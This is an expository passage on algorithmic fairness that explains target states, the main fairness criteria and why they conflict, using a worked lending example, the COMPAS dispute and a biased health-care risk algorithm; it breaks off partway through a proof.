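# Choosing a target state for algorithmic fairness: the ethical choice and the mathematical trade-offs

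## What a target state is and how fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated systems treat different groups of people and how designers might change that treatment. Some of these systems score people, as when a bank estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan. Others select people, or depict them, as an image generator does when asked for a picture of a doctor. The results always form some pattern across groups, such as the shares of female and male applicants who get a job. Designers can change that pattern by changing the training data, the training objective or the rule that turns a score into a decision. A system's target state is the pattern that its designers build or correct it to produce.

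The idea of a target state comes from political philosophy, where "ideal theory" means describing a perfectly just world first and then judging the actual one against it. According to Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, this description gives decision-makers "a target state to aspire towards" and a way to measure current injustice by its distance from the ideal. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most technical work on fairness does the same thing on a small scale. Researchers begin with an ideal, for instance that a person's sex should make no difference to whether she gets a loan. They turn it into a fairness metric, a number that measures how far two groups are from parity, and then adjust the model to reduce that number while keeping as much accuracy as they can. Choosing the metric already requires judgement, because "makes no difference"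 could mean that sex and loan decisions are statistically unrelated, or that sex has no causal effect on the decision. The same case can be fair under one reading and unfair under the other.

A fairness metric can be used only for diagnosis, to prompt an investigation into why two groups differ. But Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks observe in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* that in practice metrics also "serve as target states for corrective interventions", meaning that people change a system to bring the metric to a chosen value. They think the field's preoccupation with target states is misguided because it ignores what happens once a system is in use, but the term is useful whether or not they are right. The usual way to pursue a target is with a fairness constraint, a rule added to training or decision-making that forces the chosen metric to hold exactly or approximately.

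### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and wants to predict whether each applicant would repay. The outcome, or label, Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. A model uses the application form to produce a score S, an estimate from 0 to 1 of the probability of repayment. To keep the arithmetic short, S takes only three values in this example.

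| Score | Applicants in A | Of whom repay | Applicants in B | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 200 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 1,000 | 440 |

The bottom row gives each group's base rate, the share of its members with a positive outcome. It is 56% in A and 44% in B. In both groups, each score matches the share of people with that score who repay. For example, exactly half of the people who score 0.5 repay.

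That second feature is close to what ordinary machine learning produces. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in their textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that the best possible score, the true frequency of positive outcomes among people with the same recorded features, has this property for every group. They also trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, without any fairness correction. Its scores were close to the true frequencies for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. For this to work, the model has to be able to detect group membership, either from an explicit field or from other features that reveal it.

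A score is still only an estimate, and the lender has to say yes or no. A classifier is any rule that maps what the lender knows about an applicant to a yes or a no. The simplest kind is a threshold rule, which approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. Where should the cut-off go? Say a repaid loan earns the lender 3 and a default costs 2. A loan to someone who repays with probability p is then worth, on average,

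3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

which is zero at p = 0.4. Applicants who score 0.5 bring in 0.5 each on average, those who score 0.8 bring in 2, and those who score 0.2 would lose the lender 1. So the lender approves the upper two scores and refuses the lowest, for an expected profit of 1,000 from group A and 600 from group B. The cut-off depends on the stakes. Had the two kinds of mistake been equally costly, it would have been at one half.

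D = 1 means an approval and D = 0 means a refusal. The two possible decisions and two possible outcomes combine into four cells, which together form the confusion matrix.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): approved, repay | 520 | 360 |
| False positives (FP): approved, default | 280 | 240 |
| False negatives (FN): refused, would have repaid | 40 | 80 |
| True negatives (TN): refused, would have defaulted | 160 | 320 |

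A real lender could not fill in the last two rows, since it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. In this invented case, where those figures are known, the lender makes 320 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy, the crudest measure, is 68% in both. But loans that went bad make up a larger share of the mistakes in A, and refusals of people who would have repaid make up a larger share in B.

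### The criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. Barocas and colleagues sort them into three families, which equalise across groups how often applicants are selected, how often the classifier errs, and how often applicants with a given score have the predicted outcome. In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group and the vertical bar means "given that".

**Demographic parity** requires that each group be selected at the same rate:

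P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity is also called statistical parity or independence. The lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so it fails. It also fails a common looser version, which requires one group's rate to be at least four fifths of the other's, because the ratio here is 0.75. Some writers connect that version to the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law. The formula doesn't include the outcome Y, so an auditor can check demographic parity without knowing who repaid.

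**Equal error rates** brings the outcome in. Two rates matter. The true positive rate is TP/(TP + FN), the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves. The false positive rate is FP/(FP + TN), the share of eventual defaulters whom the lender approves. Both must match across groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion as equalized odds, and Barocas and colleagues call it separation. The idea is that decisions may differ between groups only as far as outcomes do. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would always meet the criterion, but in this example would fail demographic parity, with approval rates of 56% and 44%. The actual lender fails equalized odds on both rates, with true positive rates of 92.9% and 81.8% and false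 positive rates of 63.6% and 42.9%.

**Equal opportunity**, from the same paper, keeps only the first half of that demand:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This criterion requires that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they are in. It doesn't constrain the treatment of people who would default. In the example, 18.2% of creditworthy members of B are turned away, compared with 7.1% of creditworthy members of A.

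The third family turns the conditioning around. It starts from the score or the decision and asks what happened afterwards. **Calibration within groups** requires that a score mean what it says in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

**Sufficiency** asks only that a score mean the same thing in each group, whatever that is:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

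A score from 1 to 10 can satisfy sufficiency, but it cannot be calibrated in the strict sense because a 7 is not a probability. The difference is small, since Barocas and colleagues prove that relabeling the values of a sufficient score can make it calibrated, and many authors use "calibration" for both properties. Both properties describe the set of people who receive a given score, not any individual in it. For example, half of the people who receive a calibrated score of 0.5 repay.

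**Predictive parity** applies the same idea to the decision rather than the score:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity compares groups by their predictive value, TP/(TP + FP), which is the share of approved people who repay. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that a calibrated score does not guarantee equal predictive values, because two groups can have differently distributed scores above the same cut-off. Suppose that half of the approved applicants in group A scored 0.5 and half scored 0.8, while in group B two thirds scored 0.5 and one third scored 0.8. If the score is calibrated, the expected repayment rate is 65% in group A and 60% in group B. Someone who looked only at default rates among borrowers might conclude that the lender was more lenient towards group B, although it applied the same cut-off to everybody.

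| Quantity | Criterion that equalises it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (a fact about the applicants) | 56% | 44% |
| Approval rate | Demographic parity | 80% | 60% |
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity; equal error rates | 92.9% | 81.8% |
| False positive rate | Equal error rates | 63.6% | 42.9% |
| Predictive value | Predictive parity | 65% | 60% |
| Share repaying at scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Calibration within groups | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 50%, 80% |

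So the lender satisfies calibration and fails everything else on the list. It could remove any one of the gaps, but how it does so matters. For example, it could make the approval rates equal by refusing another 200 people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains. Removing a gap usually also reduces profit or accuracy. Economists use the term Pareto frontier for the set of decision rules whose fairness cannot improve without a loss of performance, and whose performance cannot improve without a loss of fairness.

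"Positive" is a label that the analyst assigns, and it does not necessarily mean good. In the lending example, a positive decision is a loan, which the applicant wants. But analysts who build models to detect default often code default as the positive class, which swaps false positives and false negatives. Even Hardt and colleagues give "default on loan" as an example of Y at one point and "not defaulting on a loan" as an example of Y = 1 at another. In criminal justice, where the best-known dispute over these measures took place, the positive decision is normally a burden.

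### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker in 2016 was Northpointe, now called equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software returns a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 to 10 high. The software does not use race as an input. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

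In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS. The reporters had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. The article opens with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is black and was 18, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS rated her 8. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools. He had earlier served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS rated him 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

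Two cases prove very little, and the charge of bias was based on the error rates. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted every medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and published a confusion matrix for each race. The first row below is calculated from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
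| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. Within this group, black defendants were thus nearly twice as likely to be wrongly rated as likely to reoffend. White defendants more often benefited from the opposite mistake, a low score for someone who went on to reoffend. ProPublica also ran a regression that held criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending constant, and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

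Northpointe (now Equivant) rejected ProPublica's whole analysis. Its *Response to ProPublica* alleges misspecified regressions, wrongly defined measures of discrimination and a misreading of what model errors mean. The company judged fairness by predictive parity. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of the black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, as did 59% of the white ones, so a judge could read the label in much the same way for either group. Other critics preferred to check calibration. Chouldechova analysed the same data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and met predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher, but that its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cut-offs.

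Some of the dispute was over details, most of which turned out not to matter much. Northpointe complained that grouping medium scores with high ones had inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the disparity was larger when only high scores were counted, as the company preferred, with black defendants three times as likely to be falsely rated high risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later showed that ProPublica had assembled its two-year sample in a way that overstated the overall reoffending rate, which should have been 36.2% instead of 45.1%. That error distorts the predictive values, so the 63% and 59% should be read with some caution. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the basis of ProPublica's charge.

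The choice of denominator can reverse the disparity between groups. ProPublica's false positive rates, 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, are shares of the people who did not reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry instead describes the false positive rate as the share of wrong predictions among everyone predicted to reoffend. That share is one minus the predictive value, not the false positive rate, and on ProPublica's counts it is 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants.

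Like group A in the lending example, Black defendants in the COMPAS table have a higher base rate, a higher false positive rate, a lower false negative rate and a slightly higher predictive value. The arithmetic is much the same in both cases, but a false positive for group A is a loan that a stricter lender would have refused, while for a defendant it can be a stay in jail. Chouldechova traces the gap in COMPAS error rates directly to the gap in base rates, and proves that a tool with predictive parity could not have avoided it.

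Both sides applied reasonable measures to the same few thousand people, but the measures reflected the concerns of different parties. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant labeled high risk is to reoffend, and COMPAS did about equally well on this for both races. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being labeled high risk anyway, and that chance depended heavily on race. ProPublica later quoted an observer who said that to the sentencer the tool "might be unbiased", while to a criminal defendant "it could be biased".

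## Why the data cannot choose the target

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which pattern of scores COMPAS ought to produce, so more records from Broward County would not have settled their dispute. Data describe a distribution, such as how many people in each group applied for a loan and how many repaid. A target is a claim about which distribution a system ought to produce, and justifying one requires a premise about what is fair that is not in the data.

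A designer might hope to avoid the problem by making the model as accurate as possible and leaving fairness out of it. But training for accuracy adopts a target too. Suppose the lender's model gives the score s to a type of applicant, and a share p of those applicants repay. The expected squared error, a standard measure of how far scores are from outcomes, is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²

The derivative with respect to s is 2(s − p), so the error is smallest when s = p. The most accurate score is therefore the recorded repayment rate, and the average score in each group equals that group's base rate, 0.56 in A and 0.44 in B. The model reproduces the recorded gap of 12 points, which the lender's cut-off then widens to 20 points in the approval rates. Reproducing the recorded outcomes may be a good target, but a lender needs a reason to choose it, as with any other target.

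For example, when the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to assign grades. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that the algorithm fitted students' marks to their school's past results, so a strong student at a school with weak past results had her mark capped by other people's performance. This disproportionately lowered the marks of poorer and ethnic minority students, and after a public outcry the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues think the algorithm worked as its designers intended, and it was a good algorithm if the only test was how well it reproduced historical results.

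### Two assumptions about what the data measure

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) explains what sort of premise is missing by separating three "spaces". The construct space contains the real traits on which a decision-maker would like to base a decision, the observed space contains the features that someone can measure, and the decision space contains the results. For instance, a college might want to admit students with grit. Grit belongs to the construct space, a student's score on a grit survey to the observed space, and the student's admission or rejection to the decision space.

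An algorithm only connects the observed space to the decision space. Friedler and colleagues, however, define fairness as giving similar decisions to people with similar real traits. Nobody can observe real traits directly, so anyone who calls a system fair is assuming something about those traits.

Friedler and colleagues formalise two such assumptions, or "worldviews". Under "what you see is what you get", the observed features preserve the real differences between people, apart from a small error. For a college, this means some combination of test scores and school grades correctly compares applicants' true abilities. Under "we're all equal", the groups have almost the same distribution of real traits, so a large gap in the observed features must come from measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, function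 differently for African-American students.

"We're all equal" can also mean that decision-makers should treat the groups as if they did not differ, even if they really do, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Both readings lead to the same mathematics, but the first is a factual claim that could be false, while the second is a moral claim.

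If the observed data show a large gap between groups, the two worldviews cannot both be factually true, but both could be false, since the groups might differ somewhat and the measurements might exaggerate the difference. Friedler and colleagues allow for this, but note that people who suspect biased measurement often assume equality in practice because they know so little about the construct space. This is understandable, but not knowing the size of a gap is weak evidence that it is zero.

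Each worldview supports a different kind of model. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the data are trustworthy, a rule that treats people similarly when they look similar in the data is fair. (A strict yes-or-no rule cannot fully do this, because any cut-off separates some people who are nearly identical.) If the groups are really equal, a rule that gives each group a similar distribution of decisions avoids discrimination between them. But if the groups do differ, equalising their decisions disadvantages the better-qualified group.

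In the lending example, a lender who trusts the records keeps the cut-off at 0.4 and approves 800 applicants from group A and 600 from group B. A lender who believes the groups are equally creditworthy approves 800 from each, which means approving another 200 people from B who scored 0.2. According to the records, each of those loans will lose 1 on average, or 200 in total. But if the groups are equally creditworthy, B contains 560 good borrowers, not the 440 in the records, and at least part of the predicted loss is not real. The table of scores and repayments looks the same whether or not the groups are equally creditworthy.

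*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same reasoning to criminal justice. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high, and a model trained on the records will probably learn to discriminate. The designer usually can't measure the true reoffending rate, so has to make an assumption about it.

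### Choosing what to predict

Designers often make this choice unknowingly when they decide which column of the data the model should predict. The best-known example comes from American health care, where health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

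Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores that a widely used algorithm gave patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' health records. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

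The researchers compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Black patients have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on White patients who are equally ill. Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). The money was also spent on different kinds of care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* mentions emergency visits for complications of diabetes and hypertension as a typical expense for Black patients.

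Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the effect on enrolment. According to NIHCM, an American health-care research foundation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the threshold were equally healthy in both races. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients nationwide. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased*, it confirmed the bias, finding 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than White patients.

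Yet the algorithm was good at predicting costs, the task its developers had set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study that reused the data, points out that the classifiers predicted costs equally well for both races. An auditor who compared the scores with costs would have found little wrong, but comparing the same scores with illness would have revealed a large racial bias.

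*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to study how such choices come about. Organisations usually start with a vague goal, and somebody has to translate it into a quantity that a model can predict. An employer who wants "good" salespeople might care that they are personable, but find that hard to measure and settle for sales figures. The team in the study negotiated its problem definitions as it went along, rarely with explicit moral considerations in mind.

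The choice of label can create a disparity even if the modelling is flawless. The quality an employer chooses to predict may be distributed unevenly between groups, or the available features may predict it less well for one group. The records may also be less accurate for one group, as when analysts use arrest records to measure crime. Inaccurate records are especially hard to catch because the test data usually contain the same errors as the training data, so a prediction that matches a wrong label is counted as correct.

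Sometimes the label is accurate but the goal itself is objectionable. Passi and Barocas describe how American universities use predictions to get the most revenue from their financial aid. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship that would pay for one needy student and split it among four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, which brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. The results would have been different if the university had asked how to enrol the most diverse class with a given graduation rate.

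Cost was a poor proxy for medical need, but designers often have several defensible labels and no obvious best one. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) note in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that even a loan default needs a definition, since the creditor has to decide how many months of missed payments count. Suppose that 120 of the recorded defaulters in group B paid late but in full, and that nobody in group A did. B's base rate of repayment is 44% if late payers count as defaulters and 56%, the same as A's, if they don't. The whole gap between the groups depends on how the creditor defines default, even though the borrowers' behavior is the same in both cases.

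Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure how much such choices matter when a fixed number of places must be filled. They count the people whose selection would change if the designer switched to another reasonable model. Using the health data from the Obermeyer study, they find that changing the label can change considerably more selections than switching between models that predict the same label with nearly equal accuracy.

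### Metrics that take the label for granted

Many fairness metrics compare predictions with the recorded label, so they can inherit its problems. Wachter and colleagues call a metric bias-preserving if a classifier that predicts every label correctly is certain to satisfy it. They call all other metrics bias-transforming.

A lender with such a classifier would satisfy equal error rates, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration, which are all bias-preserving. It would still violate demographic parity, which is bias-transforming, because the base rates differ. Wachter and colleagues apply the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and count 13 as bias-preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without explicitly using a protected attribute such as race or sex. In the hospital case, a perfect predictor of cost would have passed every test of equal error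 rates and still ranked patients by unequal spending.

The test is useful, but the terms "bias-preserving" and "bias-transforming" sound more judgmental than they are. Wachter and colleagues define bias neutrally, as any systematic preference for making positive decisions about one group. Preserving a bias in this sense is harmless if the label is sound and the gap between groups is acceptable. They acknowledge that a reader who sees no problem with existing inequality has no reason to object to metrics that preserve it. Their own objection rests on European Union law, which in their reading aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. They conclude that an organisation that uses a bias-preserving metric may have to justify the resulting disparities. They also do not think every bias-transforming metric is appropriate, because people must decide explicitly which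 disparities a system should have and may decide badly.

### Modelling a world that does not exist

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) propose making that decision before training begins, by describing the world in which the prediction should be accurate. In this "fictitious, normatively desired" world, protected attributes such as ethnicity have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features such as income.

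No data from such a world exist, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate them by altering real data, a process they call warping. Their method preserves each person's rank within their group. For example, if a non-White defendant's number of prior offences is at the 5th percentile for non-White people of the same age, the method replaces it with the number at the 5th percentile for White people of that age. The designer then trains an ordinary model on the warped data to be as accurate as possible.

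Bothmann and colleagues warped the COMPAS data. The predicted reoffending rate of non-White defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, although about a quarter of them received a higher prediction than before. The average for White defendants hardly changed. For one 63-year-old man, warping reduced the number of prior offences from 23 to 15 and the predicted chance of reoffending from 83% to 30%. These numbers depend on a simple causal diagram that they assumed to be correct for the demonstration. If the diagram is wrong, the correction is wrong too, and nobody can check the result against data from the imaginary world.

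Removing the effect of group membership requires a baseline, and even a correct causal diagram would not determine which one to use. If the lender gives group B's applicants the score distribution of group A, it will approve 80% of both groups. If it gives group A's applicants the distribution of group B, it will approve 60% of both. With a baseline halfway between the two, it will approve 70%. Bothmann and colleagues consider all such baselines equally valid ways of making group membership irrelevant, but applicants would care which one the lender chose.

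Bothmann and colleagues accept that their method needs moral input. They list three questions that nobody can answer empirically: what makes two people equal for a given task, which attributes deserve protection, and how treatment should depend on a person's merit. The fictitious world is useful because it forces designers to write down their answers.

### How much of the dispute is about facts

A sceptic might reply that most real disputes about fairness are factual, because they concern whether the label is wrong for one group or what caused the gap, and evidence can answer both questions. There is a lot of truth in this. In the hospital case, the programme's stated purpose was to help patients with complex health needs. Given that purpose, the medical records showed, without any theory of justice, that cost was a misleading label.

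Researchers can sometimes check even crime data in this way. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people were speeding. After adjusting for this estimate, the researchers found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods. Findings like this can refute the assumption that the data are trustworthy, and other findings could refute the assumption that two groups are equal.

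But we cannot answer some factual questions with the available data, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how much can depend on them. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will give them the higher score, because the police are more likely to arrest them. Adding neighbourhood to the model would then improve its predictions of arrests and worsen its predictions of crime.

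Whether this happens depends on how neighbourhood and crime are related among people with the same record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests but still had to simulate the crimes, because nobody observes all of them. Designers in this position have to guess, and even those with the same moral values may guess differently.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world, from societal bias, objectionable features of the world that the data may record accurately. Perfect measurement would remove only statistical bias. Even a perfect record of crime would reflect injustices in society, including decisions about what to define as a crime.

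Suppose investigators prove that the 12-point gap in repayment is real, and that employers cause all of it by discriminating against group B and paying its members less. One lender says the risk is real and a bank should lend according to risk. Another says people who have already lost wages to discrimination should not also lose loans because of it. The lenders agree on all the facts but disagree about who should bear the consequences of an injustice that neither the bank nor the applicants committed.

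College admissions raise a similar problem. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that rewards achievement at the time of application, another that looks for potential at birth, and a third that tries to even out differences of social class. Evidence could show how much of a gap in test scores is due to bad schools, but not whether a college ought to compensate for them. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who sees such disagreements as being about when in a person's life society should stop levelling the playing field and start holding people responsible for their choices.

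Even the hospital case requires a judgement of this kind. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, a factual claim that could be false. If moderately ill patients benefited more, a hospital would have to choose between helping the sickest people and doing the most good overall. The sceptic is right that evidence can rule out many bad labels, and that people should look for it before they argue about values. But evidence can only show that a label is bad for a particular purpose, and people have to choose that purpose.

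### Can prediction stay neutral?

One response is to keep these judgements out of the model. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, distinguish the prediction task from the decision task. The prediction should describe the world as accurately as possible, including its injustices. The moral judgements should go into a separate rule for distributing resources.

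Their main example is an employment agency with a limited number of training places. Suppose that women stay unemployed for longer than men because employers discriminate against them. If the agency forces its model to predict the same risk for both sexes, the model will hide the women's greater need, and they will get no extra help. An accurate model lets the agency see the problem and give women more places. This is a strong argument against changing predictions by default. It also exposes a limit of the fictitious world, where the women's disadvantage would disappear from the data along with their claim to extra help. (Bothmann and colleagues leave policies that deliberately favour a group to future work.)

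Still, prediction and decision are less separate than they seem, because someone has to choose what to predict, and Kuppler and colleagues themselves make that choice part of the decision task. The hospital's algorithm was not neutral even though it predicted cost accurately.

The designer also influences who suffers from a model's mistakes. Kuppler and colleagues argue that everyone should face the same probability of a prediction error. That is itself a target for the prediction task, and accuracy alone does not achieve it. The lender is equally accurate in both groups, but an applicant who scores 0.5 faces a 50% chance of a wrong decision, while applicants who score 0.2 or 0.8 face a 20% chance. The lender could reduce that inequality by collecting better information about applicants who score 0.5, but not simply by reporting the existing probabilities more faithfully.

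The proposal also depends on what happens after the prediction. Kuppler and colleagues want an accurate model so that a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker" can correct for injustice. If such a person exists and has the power to change the decision rule, this arrangement is probably the best one, because everyone can see the facts separately from the moral choice. The hospital set automatic enrolment at a fixed percentile of the score. Unless somebody changes a rule like that, any disparity in the scores carries over into the decisions.

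## Why the main fairness criteria cannot all hold

Suppose the lender trusts its repayment records and only has to choose a fairness criterion. It cannot satisfy demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration all at once, although each sounds reasonable, because its two groups repay at different rates, 56% and 44%, and its model cannot predict exactly who will repay. A better model that still made some errors would not remove the conflict.

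### Predictive value and error rates

Chouldechova traced the COMPAS dispute to an identity that follows from the confusion matrix. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. Write FPR for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate (the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses) and PPV for the predictive value. The group contains pN good borrowers and (1 − p)N defaulters, so

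TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

FP = (1 − p)N × FPR

Since PPV = TP/(TP + FP), the number of bad loans for each good one is

FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Substituting the first two lines into the third and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The lender's figures fit:

Group A: 0.56/0.44 × 0.35/0.65 × 0.929 = 0.636

Group B: 0.44/0.56 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.818 = 0.429

The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds that a member of the group repays. It is 1.27 in A and 0.79 in B, and the lender's decisions cannot change it. When base rates differ like this, groups with equal predictive value cannot also have equal error rates. If predictive value and the false negative rate were the same in both groups, the false positive rate would have to be 1.62 times as high in A as in B. For example, if B had the same predictive value as A (65%) and the same true positive rate (92.9%), B's false positive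 rate would be 39.3%, against 63.6% in A.

The criteria can all hold in two cases, but neither is of much use here. In the first, the lender never approves anyone who would default, so its false positive rate is zero and its predictive value is 100% in both groups, whatever the base rates. This lender cannot make only safe loans, because a fifth of its best applicants default. In the second, the lender never approves a good borrower, so either both sides of the identity can be zero or the predictive value is zero.

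### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows that the conflict arises even when scores are not turned into yes-or-no decisions. The paper considers three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in each group for people with a positive outcome, and the same average score in each group for people with a negative outcome. The last two, called balance conditions, extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The lender's score is calibrated but fails both balance conditions. People who repay average 0.65 in A and 0.55 in B, and people who default average 0.45 in A and 0.35 in B.

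Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof needs two straight lines. Let y be the average score of people who repay and x the average score of people who default, and suppose both are the same in each group. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay. (The 400 members of A who score 0.8 contribute 320 to the total, and 320 of them repay.) So

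Group A: 440x + 560y = 560

Group B: 560x + 440y = 440

Rearranging gives x = 1.27(1 − y) for A and x = 0.79(1 − y) for B, using the same odds of repayment as before. The two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone who repays scores 1 and everyone who defaults scores 0.

If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the contradiction disappears. The lender could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that score would not help predict who will repay. A more informative score may or may not meet the conditions.

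The theorem holds even if the model is given the exact share of people with each set of features who have a positive outcome, and even if it uses group membership and assigns scores partly at random. Collecting more records with the same features therefore would not remove the conflict. Replacing the model with human judges would not remove it either, because the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. How closely an imperfect score can meet the conditions depends on the size of the gap in base rates.

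### Two criteria at a time

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ. They apply the criteria to the whole score, so demographic parity means that the same share of each group scores above any given cut-off. Equal error rates means that the same share of each group's repayers scores above any given cut-off, and likewise for defaulters.

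The proof begins with the fact that a group's approval rate is a weighted average of its true and false positive rates:

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Subtracting B's approval rate from A's and rearranging gives, at any cut-off,

gap in approval rates = p_A × (gap in TPR) + (1 − p_A) × (gap in FPR) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

For the lender, the 20-point gap in approval rates splits into 6.2, 9.1 and 4.7 points. The final bracket measures predictive signal, which is how much more likely a good borrower in B is to get a loan than a defaulter in B.

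Suppose the lender wants both demographic parity and equal error rates. Then the gaps in approval rates, TPR and FPR are all zero, and the equation leaves only

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B) = 0

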